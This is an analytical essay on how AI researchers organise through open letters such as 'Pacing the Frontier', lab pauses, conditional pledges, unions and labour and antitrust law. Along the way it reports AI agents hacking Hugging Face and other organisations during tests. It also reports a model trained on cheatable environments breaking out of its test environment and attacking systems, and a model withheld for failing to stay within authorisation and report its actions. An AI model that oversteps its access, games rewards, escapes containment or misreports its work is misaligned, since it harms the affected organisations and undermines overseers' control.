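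Governments are also unlikely to enforce such a rule for them. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) starts from a theory that states would rather rely on powerful companies than constrain them, because the companies add to national power. Reis finds this especially apparent in the United States and China, where official policies favour innovation over governance. Reis concludes that AI workers should see themselves as geopolitical actors, and proposes working with them on tools for reflecting on their role and acting together. This is a position paper and tests none of these claims. Reis also acknowledges some evidence that resistance to military work has weakened as companies have presented themselves as the democratic side in a race with China.

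Talks between the US and Chinese governments might help a little. According to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, with another exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". If the channel carried honest reports of agents escaping control, engineers in each country would have some evidence that the other side took the danger seriously.

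Both sides may share very little, though. Broadband Breakfast reports that at a conference on 2 November, Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national-security initiatives and used to work at the Pentagon, advised American negotiators to consider what information they could expect in return for their own. The advice is sensible, but if both sides follow it strictly, each will wait for the other to disclose first.

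Engineers who wanted to refuse would also have unequal protection. Anthropic was able to sue the US government and won in one of two courts. A Chinese company that publicly defied the military would probably have a much harder time. An American engineer who sees no refusals in China therefore can't tell whether her counterparts disagree with her or are afraid to speak.

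## Open letters and mass statements by AI researchers

Researchers who want to know whether others share their worries can publish a statement and see who signs it. Signing does not oblige anyone to do anything, and companies and governments can ignore the statement. It can still change what people expect of each other, and professional norms depend on those expectations.

### What a letter can do without enforcement

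Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. An anonymous poll may not create common knowledge. Suppose a company emails its engineers a poll result showing that most of them oppose building unsupervised agents. Each engineer then knows what her colleagues think, but not how many of them opened the email or whether they expect her to act on it. An engineer who would refuse an assignment only alongside others may still hesitate. A public letter reduces this doubt because the signers can all see the same list and know that the others can see it too.

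An open letter can help worried researchers find each other only if their names appear on it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Its staff verified signatures by email and published only the names of people they considered prominent enough, which gave the list more authority. But one supporter complained that new names were slow to appear, so worried academics who had kept quiet could not use the list to find each other.

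Criticising a company publicly is also safer when many people sign. If managers would punish five signers chosen at random, each signer's risk is 50 per cent in a group of ten and 0.5 per cent in a group of a thousand. Real managers would probably target the organisers, so the first people to sign still need courage. In the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, current and former lab employees asked companies not to retaliate against critics. Signing anonymously is safer still, but it doesn't show colleagues whom they could count on.

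Letters can also help leaders defend their decisions. A chief executive who delays a product can tell investors that her competitors' scientists also think the risk is serious. A reader who sometimes talks to policymakers made a similar point in a comment on Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He wrote that officials know they can't judge which issues matter, so a credible public signal lets them take a wider range of actions.

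Another reader replied that open letters from employees work when they put pressure on the signers' own management. His example was the November 2023 letter in which more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought back Sam Altman, whom it had just fired. Altman returned within days. Microsoft had offered the employees jobs, so they could have carried out the threat without giving up much, and OpenAI would have had almost nobody left. Few letters about AI risk have contained any threat.

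A letter also shows its signers' views only on the matters it covers. If a thousand engineers sign a request for government action, each learns that the others want government action, but not whether they would turn down an agent project or think less of a colleague who accepted one.

### Five statements compared

| Statement | Demand | Signers | Cost of signing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, July 2015 | An international ban on offensive weapons without meaningful human control | Thousands of AI and robotics researchers | Low, as few of them built weapons | No treaty in the next ten years |
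| Six-month pause, March 2023 | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | Tens of thousands, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk | Low for academics, higher for lab staff | No pause |
| Extinction risk, May 2023 | Treat the risk as a global priority | Hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman and Amodei | Very low | Wide publicity, but no specific demand to check |
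| Superintelligence, October 2025 | No superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | More than 100,000 people, many from outside AI | Low for most | No ban |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Government support for tools to pace automated AI development | 1,376 people, nearly all lab employees, by mid-August | Low where management agreed | Two labs endorsed it; its effect on their pauses is in dispute |

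None of the five letters and statements asked signers to refuse work on autonomous agents. The 2015 letter covered only autonomous weapons, and signing it did not commit people to much later on. Demis Hassabis signed it, and in February 2025 he helped write Google's explanation for dropping its promise not to build weapons. This did not strictly contradict the letter, which called for an international ban that never came, but his signature is a poor guide to what his company would do without a ban.

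The 2023 pause letter, from the Future of Life Institute, made the most immediate demand of the labs. Its signers wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, imposed by governments if the labs would not agree to one. Gizmodo notes that nobody enacted a firm policy to bring it about, and that Musk launched his own AI company a few months after signing. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the idea made little sense at the time, because models could not yet act coherently as agents and researchers would have learned little about agents' risks by studying them. He compares this to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. His view is convenient, since his own company would have had to stop, but he is right that a pause is more valuable when researchers have something useful to do with it.

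The 2025 statement drew an unusually broad group of signers. In a poll released with it and cited in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, about two in three American adults said nobody should create superintelligence at least until it is proven safe and controllable. According to the newsletter, the policy writer Dean Ball objected that the signers had not explained how a moratorium would work, and the blogger Scott Alexander replied that a public consensus motivates people to work out the details. Ball later joined OpenAI and signed "Pacing the Frontier", a request for someone to work out those details. He said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent.

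The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign the 2023 pause letter, but all three signed the one-sentence statement two months later, which required nothing of them. Organisers who demand a lot mostly get signatures from people who would not have to meet the demands.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for and who signed it

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its signers wrote that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They said society might need "the option to buy time" and asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

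The signers did not ask any company to slow down now and did not promise to stop work themselves. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had spoken with many of them and told Nolan that they did not want a pause. Some readers missed this, including Deseret News (2026), which reported that the engineers wanted to slow AI down until humans could be sure of controlling it.

akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from the day of publication, has 1,134 signatures, of which 867 are named and 267 anonymous. Anthropic had 533 signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total reached 1,224 the next day and 1,324 by 2 August, when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. Deseret News counted 1,376 on 12 August. Most people who were going to sign had therefore done so by the first day.

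According to figures Mowshowitz quotes, the signers made up 9.8 per cent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google's AI operations. These shares are rough, since the staff totals came from LinkedIn and include people who don't build models. The signers also include a recruiter and a few salespeople. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, and a much larger share of the field's best-known researchers signed.

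The list included much of the labs' senior leadership:

- Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann, all co-founders of Anthropic;
- Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer;
- Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and
- Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

Within hours, OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" as companies. Altman then told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. Unlike the Maven letter, which was a demand from employees to their chief executive, "Pacing the Frontier" was a joint request from employees and their managers to a third party, so it tells us little about whether employees can restrain their managers.

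The July letter also combines two positions that AI companies had already taken in early June. Anthropic argued that people should be able to slow or temporarily halt AI development if they need to, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In the same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules.

Anthropic and OpenAI employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were agreeing with their employers. Nearly a quarter of all signers still withheld their names, perhaps because they worried about future employers or online abuse, or because they worked somewhere less sympathetic. On the day the letter came out, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Days earlier, Meta had backed a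 letter in favour of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A Meta engineer might well hesitate to put their name to "Pacing the Frontier".

The signers also disagreed about what should happen once the tools exist. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll wanted to be ready for a slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while another OpenAI signer, Vie McCoy, said she opposed stopping and would fight any permanent pause. Jacob Coxon resigned six weeks after signing, while Evan Hubinger, who also signed, stayed in his job. The signatures made it common knowledge that many people in the labs want the option of slowing down, but the signers don't agree on when to use it.

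### Whether the letter caused the pauses of August 2026

In August, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had paused some training. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. Roon, the pseudonym of an OpenAI researcher who had signed the letter, asked, "Pacing the frontier success story?" He added that next time the labs should act before "any absurd loss of control events", which suggests he thought the incidents were much of the reason for the pauses.

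The order of events suggests that the incidents, rather than the letter, led to the pause, at least at OpenAI. Soon after the letter appeared, Axios reported that, by Altman's account, the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Mowshowitz, writing on 29 July, already mentioned a podcast in which Altman had described a partial halt. So OpenAI had stopped some work before the letter could have had much effect.

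On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. The announcement may have described a further step or given a fuller account of the first one. The newsletter mtslive, in *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*, attributes the pause to the breach and to evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's safety policy already committed it to pausing development at its "critical" risk level until it had better controls, and several outside experts told Nolan in July that the breach may have reached that level. The breach and the existing policy are enough to explain the pause.

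Anthropic explained its own pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On 30 July it had disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests, and on 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident. Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models. For several weeks, it also stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning environments (sets of tasks in which a model learns by trial and error). If a model can get a high score by cheating, it may learn to cheat elsewhere. To check this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, and in simulations that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Engineers used the pause to build software to catch such behaviour.

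In the same post, Anthropic describes the letter as part of a coordinated effort across the industry, which it distinguishes from a company's own decisions to put safety before speed, such as the August pauses. Anthropic had also made decisions of this second kind before anyone signed the letter. In April it froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for repair. In October Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June. If so, its longest known delay of the year came before the letter.

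Meta can be roughly compared with Anthropic. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that on 5 August Meta's Muse model hacked another company during a test. Meta blamed a misconfiguration, and Anthropic had explained its July incidents in much the same way. Yet when Anthropic announced its pause at the end of August, Nolan described it as only the second leading lab to do so, after OpenAI. An incident was therefore not enough by itself to make a lab announce a pause. The difference may be that Anthropic's leaders had signed the letter, while Meta's chief executive disliked its whole outlook. But these attitudes were older than the letter, and with so few companies we cannot separate the letter's effect from that of the attitudes.

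Regulation explains the endorsements better than it explains the pauses. In the two months before the letter, Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials raised concerns. Such sudden decisions gave companies reason to ask for a more predictable system. Mowshowitz reads the letter's mention of existing monitoring of new models as a pitch to the White House, which could then treat the request as an extension of its own policy.

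Incidents may also have given legislators more political cover than the letter did. The sponsors of three state laws opened *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) with reports of AI agents hacking companies, which they called "a warning shot to us all". Congressman Ted Lieu did connect the letter to a bill for an AI kill switch, though making that connection is much less than passing a bill.

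### Amodei's essays and the two Astra models

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September. He said he had changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer by helping to build its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He used the letter's title as his slogan and linked to the letter, but did not list it among his reasons.

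In the essay, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators. These are people from outside organisations, such as the research group METR, who get the same sort of access as employees, check whether a lab follows its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The letter deserves more credit for this commitment than for the August pauses, since its signers had asked for tools to make pacing verifiable, and embedded evaluators are one such tool. But Amodei had accepted the case for pacing by the time he signed. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the evaluators had started work by the end of November. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since announced it will also allow at least some form of embedded evaluators. A likely cause is Anthropic's example, or the wish not to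 look less careful than a rival.

In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). KTVU attributes the decision to safety concerns voiced by OpenAI's researchers. If that is right, it is among the clearest cases of AI researchers holding back an agent because of its autonomy rather than because of a customer. But they objected inside the company to a particular product, and nothing connects their objection to the letter. The tests that revealed the problem explain the decision best.

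OpenAI's restraint was brief. The company had also paused training of its most capable systems that month, but resumed after cutting off the models' internet access. On 17 November, about seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) describes this as OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded to the higher risk with more monitoring and stricter filters. It had endorsed a letter about automated AI research sixteen weeks before releasing this model, which is better at such research, but the release broke no promise because the letter contained none. Bloomberg notes that the release came days before Anthropic's share offering, and competition for business customers explains its timing better than the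 letter, the incidents or regulation.

On 30 November Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he said no specific incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. In the essay he also proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its successors, and pacing. He presented the company's voluntary steps as evidence that it believes in these principles. The best explanation for the steps is therefore that Anthropic hopes for regulation, although its new rules also suit a company that wants to look responsible.

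In *Same Song, New Ticker*, TechTrenches questions how much Anthropic gave up. Nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training starts. Anthropic had already listed the delay among the risks to investors in the S-1 it filed on 26 October. Meanwhile, it released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, though TechTrenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway. TechTrenches still believes that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

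Six weeks is a significant delay because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei. But METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic postponed only the first stage of training one model, and even a lab that stopped completely for six weeks would, at the doubled rate, make about as much progress in a year, including the pause, as it previously made in 1.8 years (2 × 46/52).

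### Critics and defenders

Some critics object that the signers asked the government for something they could do themselves. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive. Defenders reply that one lab's pause mostly helps its rivals, and that labs can't simply agree among themselves to go slower. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, and Amodei also thinks that some forms of coordination would need government support. But OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some work without any agreement, so competition leaves them some room. Carlsmith distinguishes between using part of a lead for safety, which a lab can do alone, and slowing down long enough to lose the lead, for which it needs the other labs.

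The request also fits a view that Aiken and colleagues found among AI professionals, who ranked individual researchers as the least responsible for dealing with AI's harms. An engineer can express concern by asking Washington to act, then go back to work on the same agent. Defenders could answer that her request is useful if Washington acts, and that she would probably have achieved less by refusing the work on her own. But this defense depends on a government that had argued, as The Next Web reports, that international rules would hobble the United States against China. That government has just suspended models from a leading lab, so it does not oppose all intervention, but it may be a poor partner for an international effort.

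Critics say that established companies, out of self-interest, want rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. The Next Web calls this unproven. Tools for pacing the frontier would apply first to the companies at the frontier, so they seem an unlikely way to hold back smaller ones. But a slowdown that treats everyone equally also preserves the leaders' positions, and the leaders would help design it. A company may also sincerely fear a technology and gain from rules about it, so its motive doesn't settle whether the rules are good.

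The complaint that signing takes little commitment is harder to dismiss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that people who apply to Anthropic may praise its safety practices just to show that they fit in, and an employee could sign the chief executive's letter for the same reason. But signing cannot have been an automatic show of loyalty, because about nine in ten Anthropic employees had not signed when the count was made. Some probably never saw the letter in time, and others may have disagreed with it, which would be unsurprising if only about a third of AI researchers want slower progress.

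Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, thinks the wording was too soft. He argues that ordinary readers can take "emerging risks" to mean hacked companies, while many signers mean the end of humanity. He would have asked for an option to stop before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz agrees that Soares' version is better but thinks many people would not have signed a letter with the word "stop" in it. He also thinks it is useful to separate preparing for a slowdown from starting one, because people who disagree about the danger can still support the preparation.

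The value of this compromise depends on what the signers do next. Mowshowitz expects lab employees to lose leverage over time and urges them to keep organising while they have it. A broad, mild letter could help, since anyone planning a more demanding one can start by approaching its 867 signers. If no second letter follows, the signers will have used some of the attention their jobs give them to ask for preparations, while continuing to build the systems they want to be able to slow down.

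## Pledges, unions and protection from dismissal

"Pacing the Frontier" did not commit any of its signers to stop work, so an engineer who would stop building autonomous agents if enough others did may still be waiting for someone else to stop first.

### Why everyone may wait

The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed this problem in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person in his model has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she does. If 100 researchers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the one with threshold 0 stops work even if nobody else does. The one with threshold 1 follows, then the one with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have stopped.

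Suppose each of 100 researchers will stop work once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds run from 0 to 99. The first researcher stops, then the second, and eventually all 100 do. But if the second researcher's threshold is 2 instead of 1, only the first stops. An outsider would see a mass stoppage in one group and one person stopping in the other, although the two groups are almost identical. So the fact that few engineers have refused to build agents doesn't show that few would refuse if enough others did.

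More generally, let F(x) be the number of researchers whose threshold is x or lower. Once x people have stopped, F(x) are willing to stop, so the process ends when F(x) = x. In the second group F(1) = 1, so the process ends after one person stops. But F(100) = 100 as well, so if all 100 stopped at once, none would have a reason to go back. One extra volunteer would also be enough to stop the whole group, because two people stopping would meet the next researcher's threshold, and the other 97 would follow in turn.

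The model assumes that everyone can see how many people have stopped and that each of them counts equally. But an engineer at OpenAI can't see who turned down an assignment at Anthropic, and a chief scientist's refusal would presumably influence more people than a new employee's.

### The conditional pledge

A conditional pledge is a promise to act that binds only once a stated number of others have made it, so nobody has to act first. In the group that got stuck, each researcher could promise to stop if the other 99 promised the same, and all 100 would be willing to sign.

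In May 2026 a contributor to the online forum LessWrong proposed such a pledge for AI researchers, in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* It would work as follows:

1. Organisers survey lab employees to find out whether they would sign any version of the pledge, and what would stop them.
2. They choose the number of signers needed at each lab, N, and the length of the stoppage in months, K. The proposer left both open.
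3. Each signer promises to stop work on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees at every listed lab sign.
4. A secure website checks where signers work and keeps their names confidential. It publishes a running total for each lab under a label such as "Org. A".
5. If every lab reaches N, the website publishes the names and the stoppage begins.

The labs would be OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signers could take holiday or unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The pledge covers all work that makes models more capable, so it would also stop much work unrelated to agents.

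The public totals would also help counter pluralistic ignorance, since researchers could see how many others were ready to act, while the signers' names stayed secret. Staff at all seven labs would stop together, so no signer would have to fear that stopping would only help a rival on the list. The proposer thinks the pledge would be useful even if it never took effect, because high totals would show that researchers were willing to make a sacrifice, and low totals would be evidence against leaving the industry to regulate itself.

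The pledge is hard to trigger because every lab must reach N. If each of the seven labs had an independent 80 per cent chance of reaching it, the chance that all seven would is about 21 per cent. If five labs were enough, the chance of triggering the pledge would be about 85 per cent, but the other two could keep working. A commenter estimated that the less careful labs are only two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would need staff at xAI to take part. Any lab outside the seven could also continue.

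Signers would take serious personal risks, because their names become public just as they defy managers who could dismiss them. A dismissed engineer on an H-1B visa, which ties her right to stay in the United States to a sponsoring employer, has 60 days to find another sponsor. The proposer cites an estimate that about two thirds of top AI researchers in the US were educated abroad, though some have since become citizens or permanent residents. Researchers in China may also face scrutiny from their government. The proposer concedes that every way of verifying a work email address carries some risk. Hiding the labs' names wouldn't help much either, because anyone who knows the labs' relative sizes could probably guess which is which.

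The proposal does not deal with people who sign and then keep working. Suppose N is 100 at some lab and a quarter of its signers break their promise. Only 75 people stop, and those who signed expecting 100 may go back. Organisers who expected this could set N at 134. But they would have to guess the share of false pledges, which could be high, judging by Google, where thousands signed the Maven letter and about a dozen resigned. Publishing the names gives signers some reason to keep their word, since their colleagues would know who hadn't.

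Even a successful stoppage might delay AI very little. Under the earlier model of departures, if 200 of a lab's 1,000 researchers walked out for three months, the lab would lose about ten days of progress. A stoppage would mostly help by persuading governments and colleagues, unless the signers included people who are very hard to replace.

### The case for unions

A union can do more than a pledge because it outlasts a particular dispute. In May 2026 British staff at Google DeepMind decided to unionise, partly out of concern about supplying AI to militaries. Andrias's *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* places this in a series of small successes, including a union at the crowdfunding company Kickstarter in 2020 and the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021. Only 1.3 per cent of workers in American professional and technical services belong to a union. The standard explanation is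 that tech workers are well paid and identify with management, but Andrias notes that people who chose their jobs to benefit society can also feel betrayed when their employer harms it.

Staff at the frontier labs have started to organise more informally. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees at several companies met to discuss what to do, according to The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026). One result was the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which began as a side project to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers act together. It now supports interested employees and is looking into other ways of organising.

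In a November 2026 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that such groups should use the rights and tactics of the labour movement, without necessarily becoming officially recognised unions. His main reason is that skilled AI researchers are scarce. He thinks that if a dozen of the best threatened to leave, a company would want to negotiate whether or not the law required it.

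Alexander also thinks a union could help a company that already wants to be careful. He imagines OpenAI's managers ordering researchers to build a looped transformer, a model design that does more of its reasoning internally and so leaves less for people to read. Written reasoning is one of the main ways to find out what autonomous agents are doing. The managers say Anthropic will build one if OpenAI doesn't. OpenAI's union then asks Anthropic's union whether it would strike if Anthropic tried. If it would, neither company has to worry about the other building one, although Meta or DeepSeek still could.

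Unions could also make companies' promises more credible. At the moment, if a lab promises to admit outside evaluators, nobody inside has the power to hold it to a date. A union could threaten to investigate or protest if the company broke its promise. Alexander points out that this threat might be useful even to executives who meant to keep the promise. He urges employees to organise soon, because AI that improves itself could make them replaceable as early as next year.

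### What labour law protects

Alexander is right that American employees don't need a recognised union to have legal protection. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 lets most private-sector employees act together for "mutual aid or protection". In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled that a company could not dismiss seven non-union workers for walking out of a bitterly cold machine shop. But Alexander defines protected activity too broadly when he describes it as two or more workers doing anything resembling labour activism, because protection also depends on who acts, why and how.

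The Act does not protect supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement in tasks such as hiring, dismissing, disciplining or directing other employees. The courts also exclude managers who make company policy. These exclusions would leave many of the best-known signers of "Pacing the Frontier" unprotected. An engineer who directs fifty AI agents and no people is probably not a supervisor, since the agents are not employees.

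The action's purpose must also relate to employees' interests as employees. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that this can include political matters such as the minimum wage, but said that at some point the connection becomes too weak. Alexander suggests several safety demands that are also workplace issues, including the staffing of safety teams, protection for whistleblowers and the prospect that self-improving AI will take researchers' jobs. A strike over jobs would probably qualify, but the company could settle it by guaranteeing everyone's job and keep building the AI.

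Criticising a product in public is riskier. In *NLRB v. Local 1229* (1953), the Supreme Court held that a television station could dismiss technicians for disloyalty after they handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes. The technicians were in a dispute with the station, but the leaflets did not mention it. Engineers who publicly call their employer's agent dangerous, without linking the danger to their own working conditions, could be dismissed on the same grounds.

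| What employees do | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Ask together for a larger safety team | Protected |
| Walk out over plans to automate their jobs | Probably protected, but the company may hire permanent replacements |
| Stay at work but refuse to build one agent | Generally unprotected |
| Strike for a worldwide pause in AI | Probably unprotected |
| Refuse an assignment alone, for purely personal reasons | Unprotected |

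The third row is a serious problem for a professional norm against building autonomous agents. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, treats refusing part of one's work while drawing full pay as a partial strike, and employers can usually dismiss people for it. This would probably cover researchers who refused to build a looped transformer but did the rest of their work, as well as those who honoured the LessWrong pledge by coming to work and doing only safety research. A complete walkout is safer, but the strikers lose their pay and also stop doing work that none of them objects to.

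Permanently replaced strikers keep a right to return when suitable jobs open. Replacement is therefore less drastic than Alexander implies when he says that a company can fire strikers once it has filled their jobs. But if a company illegally dismisses people, the Board can usually order only reinstatement and compensation for their losses, often years later, when the company may already have released the agent.

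Alexander argues that AI researchers barely need these protections, because a company would hesitate to dismiss dozens of people worth tens of millions of dollars each, and the publicity would be terrible. That may be true of the leading researchers, who are also the most likely to be supervisors, but it is much less true of ordinary software engineers. An engineer who refuses to build an agent for reasons unrelated to her working conditions has no legal protection and little bargaining power.

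### Antitrust law and agreements to pause

Companies that agree to pause together risk violating antitrust law. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors case by case, but they ordinarily hold agreements to limit output illegal without considering the reasons for them. A promise between labs to stop developing models looks a lot like such an agreement.

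The risk depends on how the labs coordinate. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) describes four versions of a scheme in which a lab stops when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

- Each lab decides for itself under public pressure. Felstead sees little antitrust risk, since there is no agreement.
- The labs agree to pause under set conditions. This carries the highest risk.
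- The labs each sign a contract with one auditor, who tests their models and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test still restricts another's output.
- The law requires a pause. The antitrust problem then largely disappears.

The features that make a pause trustworthy, such as commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. Safety may be no defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association argued that its code of ethics banned competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. A code that restrains AI engineers could fail for the same reason, though a ban on discussing prices is quite different from a ban on building a dangerous system. Felstead thinks a court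 might be more lenient where the risks are catastrophic, but a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

The Clayton Act of 1914 and the Norris–LaGuardia Act of 1932 let employees jointly withhold their labour, and the courts protect a union that pursues its own members' interests and does not combine with businesses. Alexander is therefore broadly right that agreements between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than agreements between companies. But in *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), a union lost this protection because it had joined with manufacturers and contractors to keep competitors out of the New York market.

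That limit affects Alexander's example of the two unions. If OpenAI's researchers contact Anthropic's on their own initiative, they have a reasonable claim to the exemption, at least where their demands concern working conditions. If Sam Altman asks them to do so because he cannot lawfully call Dario Amodei, a court might see the unions as messengers for an agreement between companies. Alexander acknowledges that the example may be on the border of legality, but he accepts the risk because very advanced AI might arrive before a court case ends, and any penalty would probably be weak. The organisers who would be named in a lawsuit may be less willing to accept that risk.

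### Leaving or staying

The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and objecting from inside it "voice". The threat of exit can make managers listen, but the most persistent critics can no longer object from inside once they leave.

OpenAI's experience in 2024 fits the second half of this. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counts eight people known for their concern about AI safety who left within a few months. They included Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team working on how to control future, more capable AI. OpenAI then dissolved the team. However, Leike had already been struggling to get the computing power the team needed, so its leaders may have had little influence left to lose.

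Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 seems to have strengthened employees' voice within AI companies. The Irish Times reported that employees at four companies discussed his posts in private chats and at dinners, and that some went on to urge executives to pause. One Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon "took the group chat public". In the same week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. The attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed many of them, so Coxon probably sped up a discussion that had begun without him.

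In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin wants more staff to object openly and sometimes to resign in public. He argues that companies listen because they fear that employees will come to see them as the villains and that hiring will become harder. His example is a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Under the draft, only the commerce secretary could seek an order to halt a model's training, only one court could grant it, and each order would expire after 45 days. After public criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws, but by Wiblin's account the change would not let states halt training themselves. Any employees who didn't know about the draft could hardly have objected to it before it leaked.

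An employee who is prepared to resign over a decision can often achieve more by telling her employer first. If the employer gives way, she has changed the decision and kept her job, and if it refuses, she can still resign. Alexander recommends that employees considering this, or considering whistleblowing, talk to Psst, a non-profit that gives tech workers legal advice. He warns that companies check who has repeatedly opened a document that later leaks. They can also guess that someone who complained internally without success is the person who later took the complaint outside the company.

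### What happened to objectors at OpenAI

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company. According to Transformer, Daniel Kokotajlo quit because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, and said he had given up equity to keep his freedom to criticise it. After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it was removing some of the more onerous language.

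The following month 13 people published the "Right to Warn" letter. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two were from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The risks they listed included AI systems that become autonomous and cause many deaths, according to The Spokesman-Review. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements about risk, provide an anonymous way to report concerns, and not punish people who go public after other channels have failed. They did not ask for a right to refuse work.

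Platformer found the accusations thin. The only specific complaint Kokotajlo made to The New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. But the signers said confidentiality agreements prevented them from saying more. If so, outsiders could not judge how serious their concerns were.

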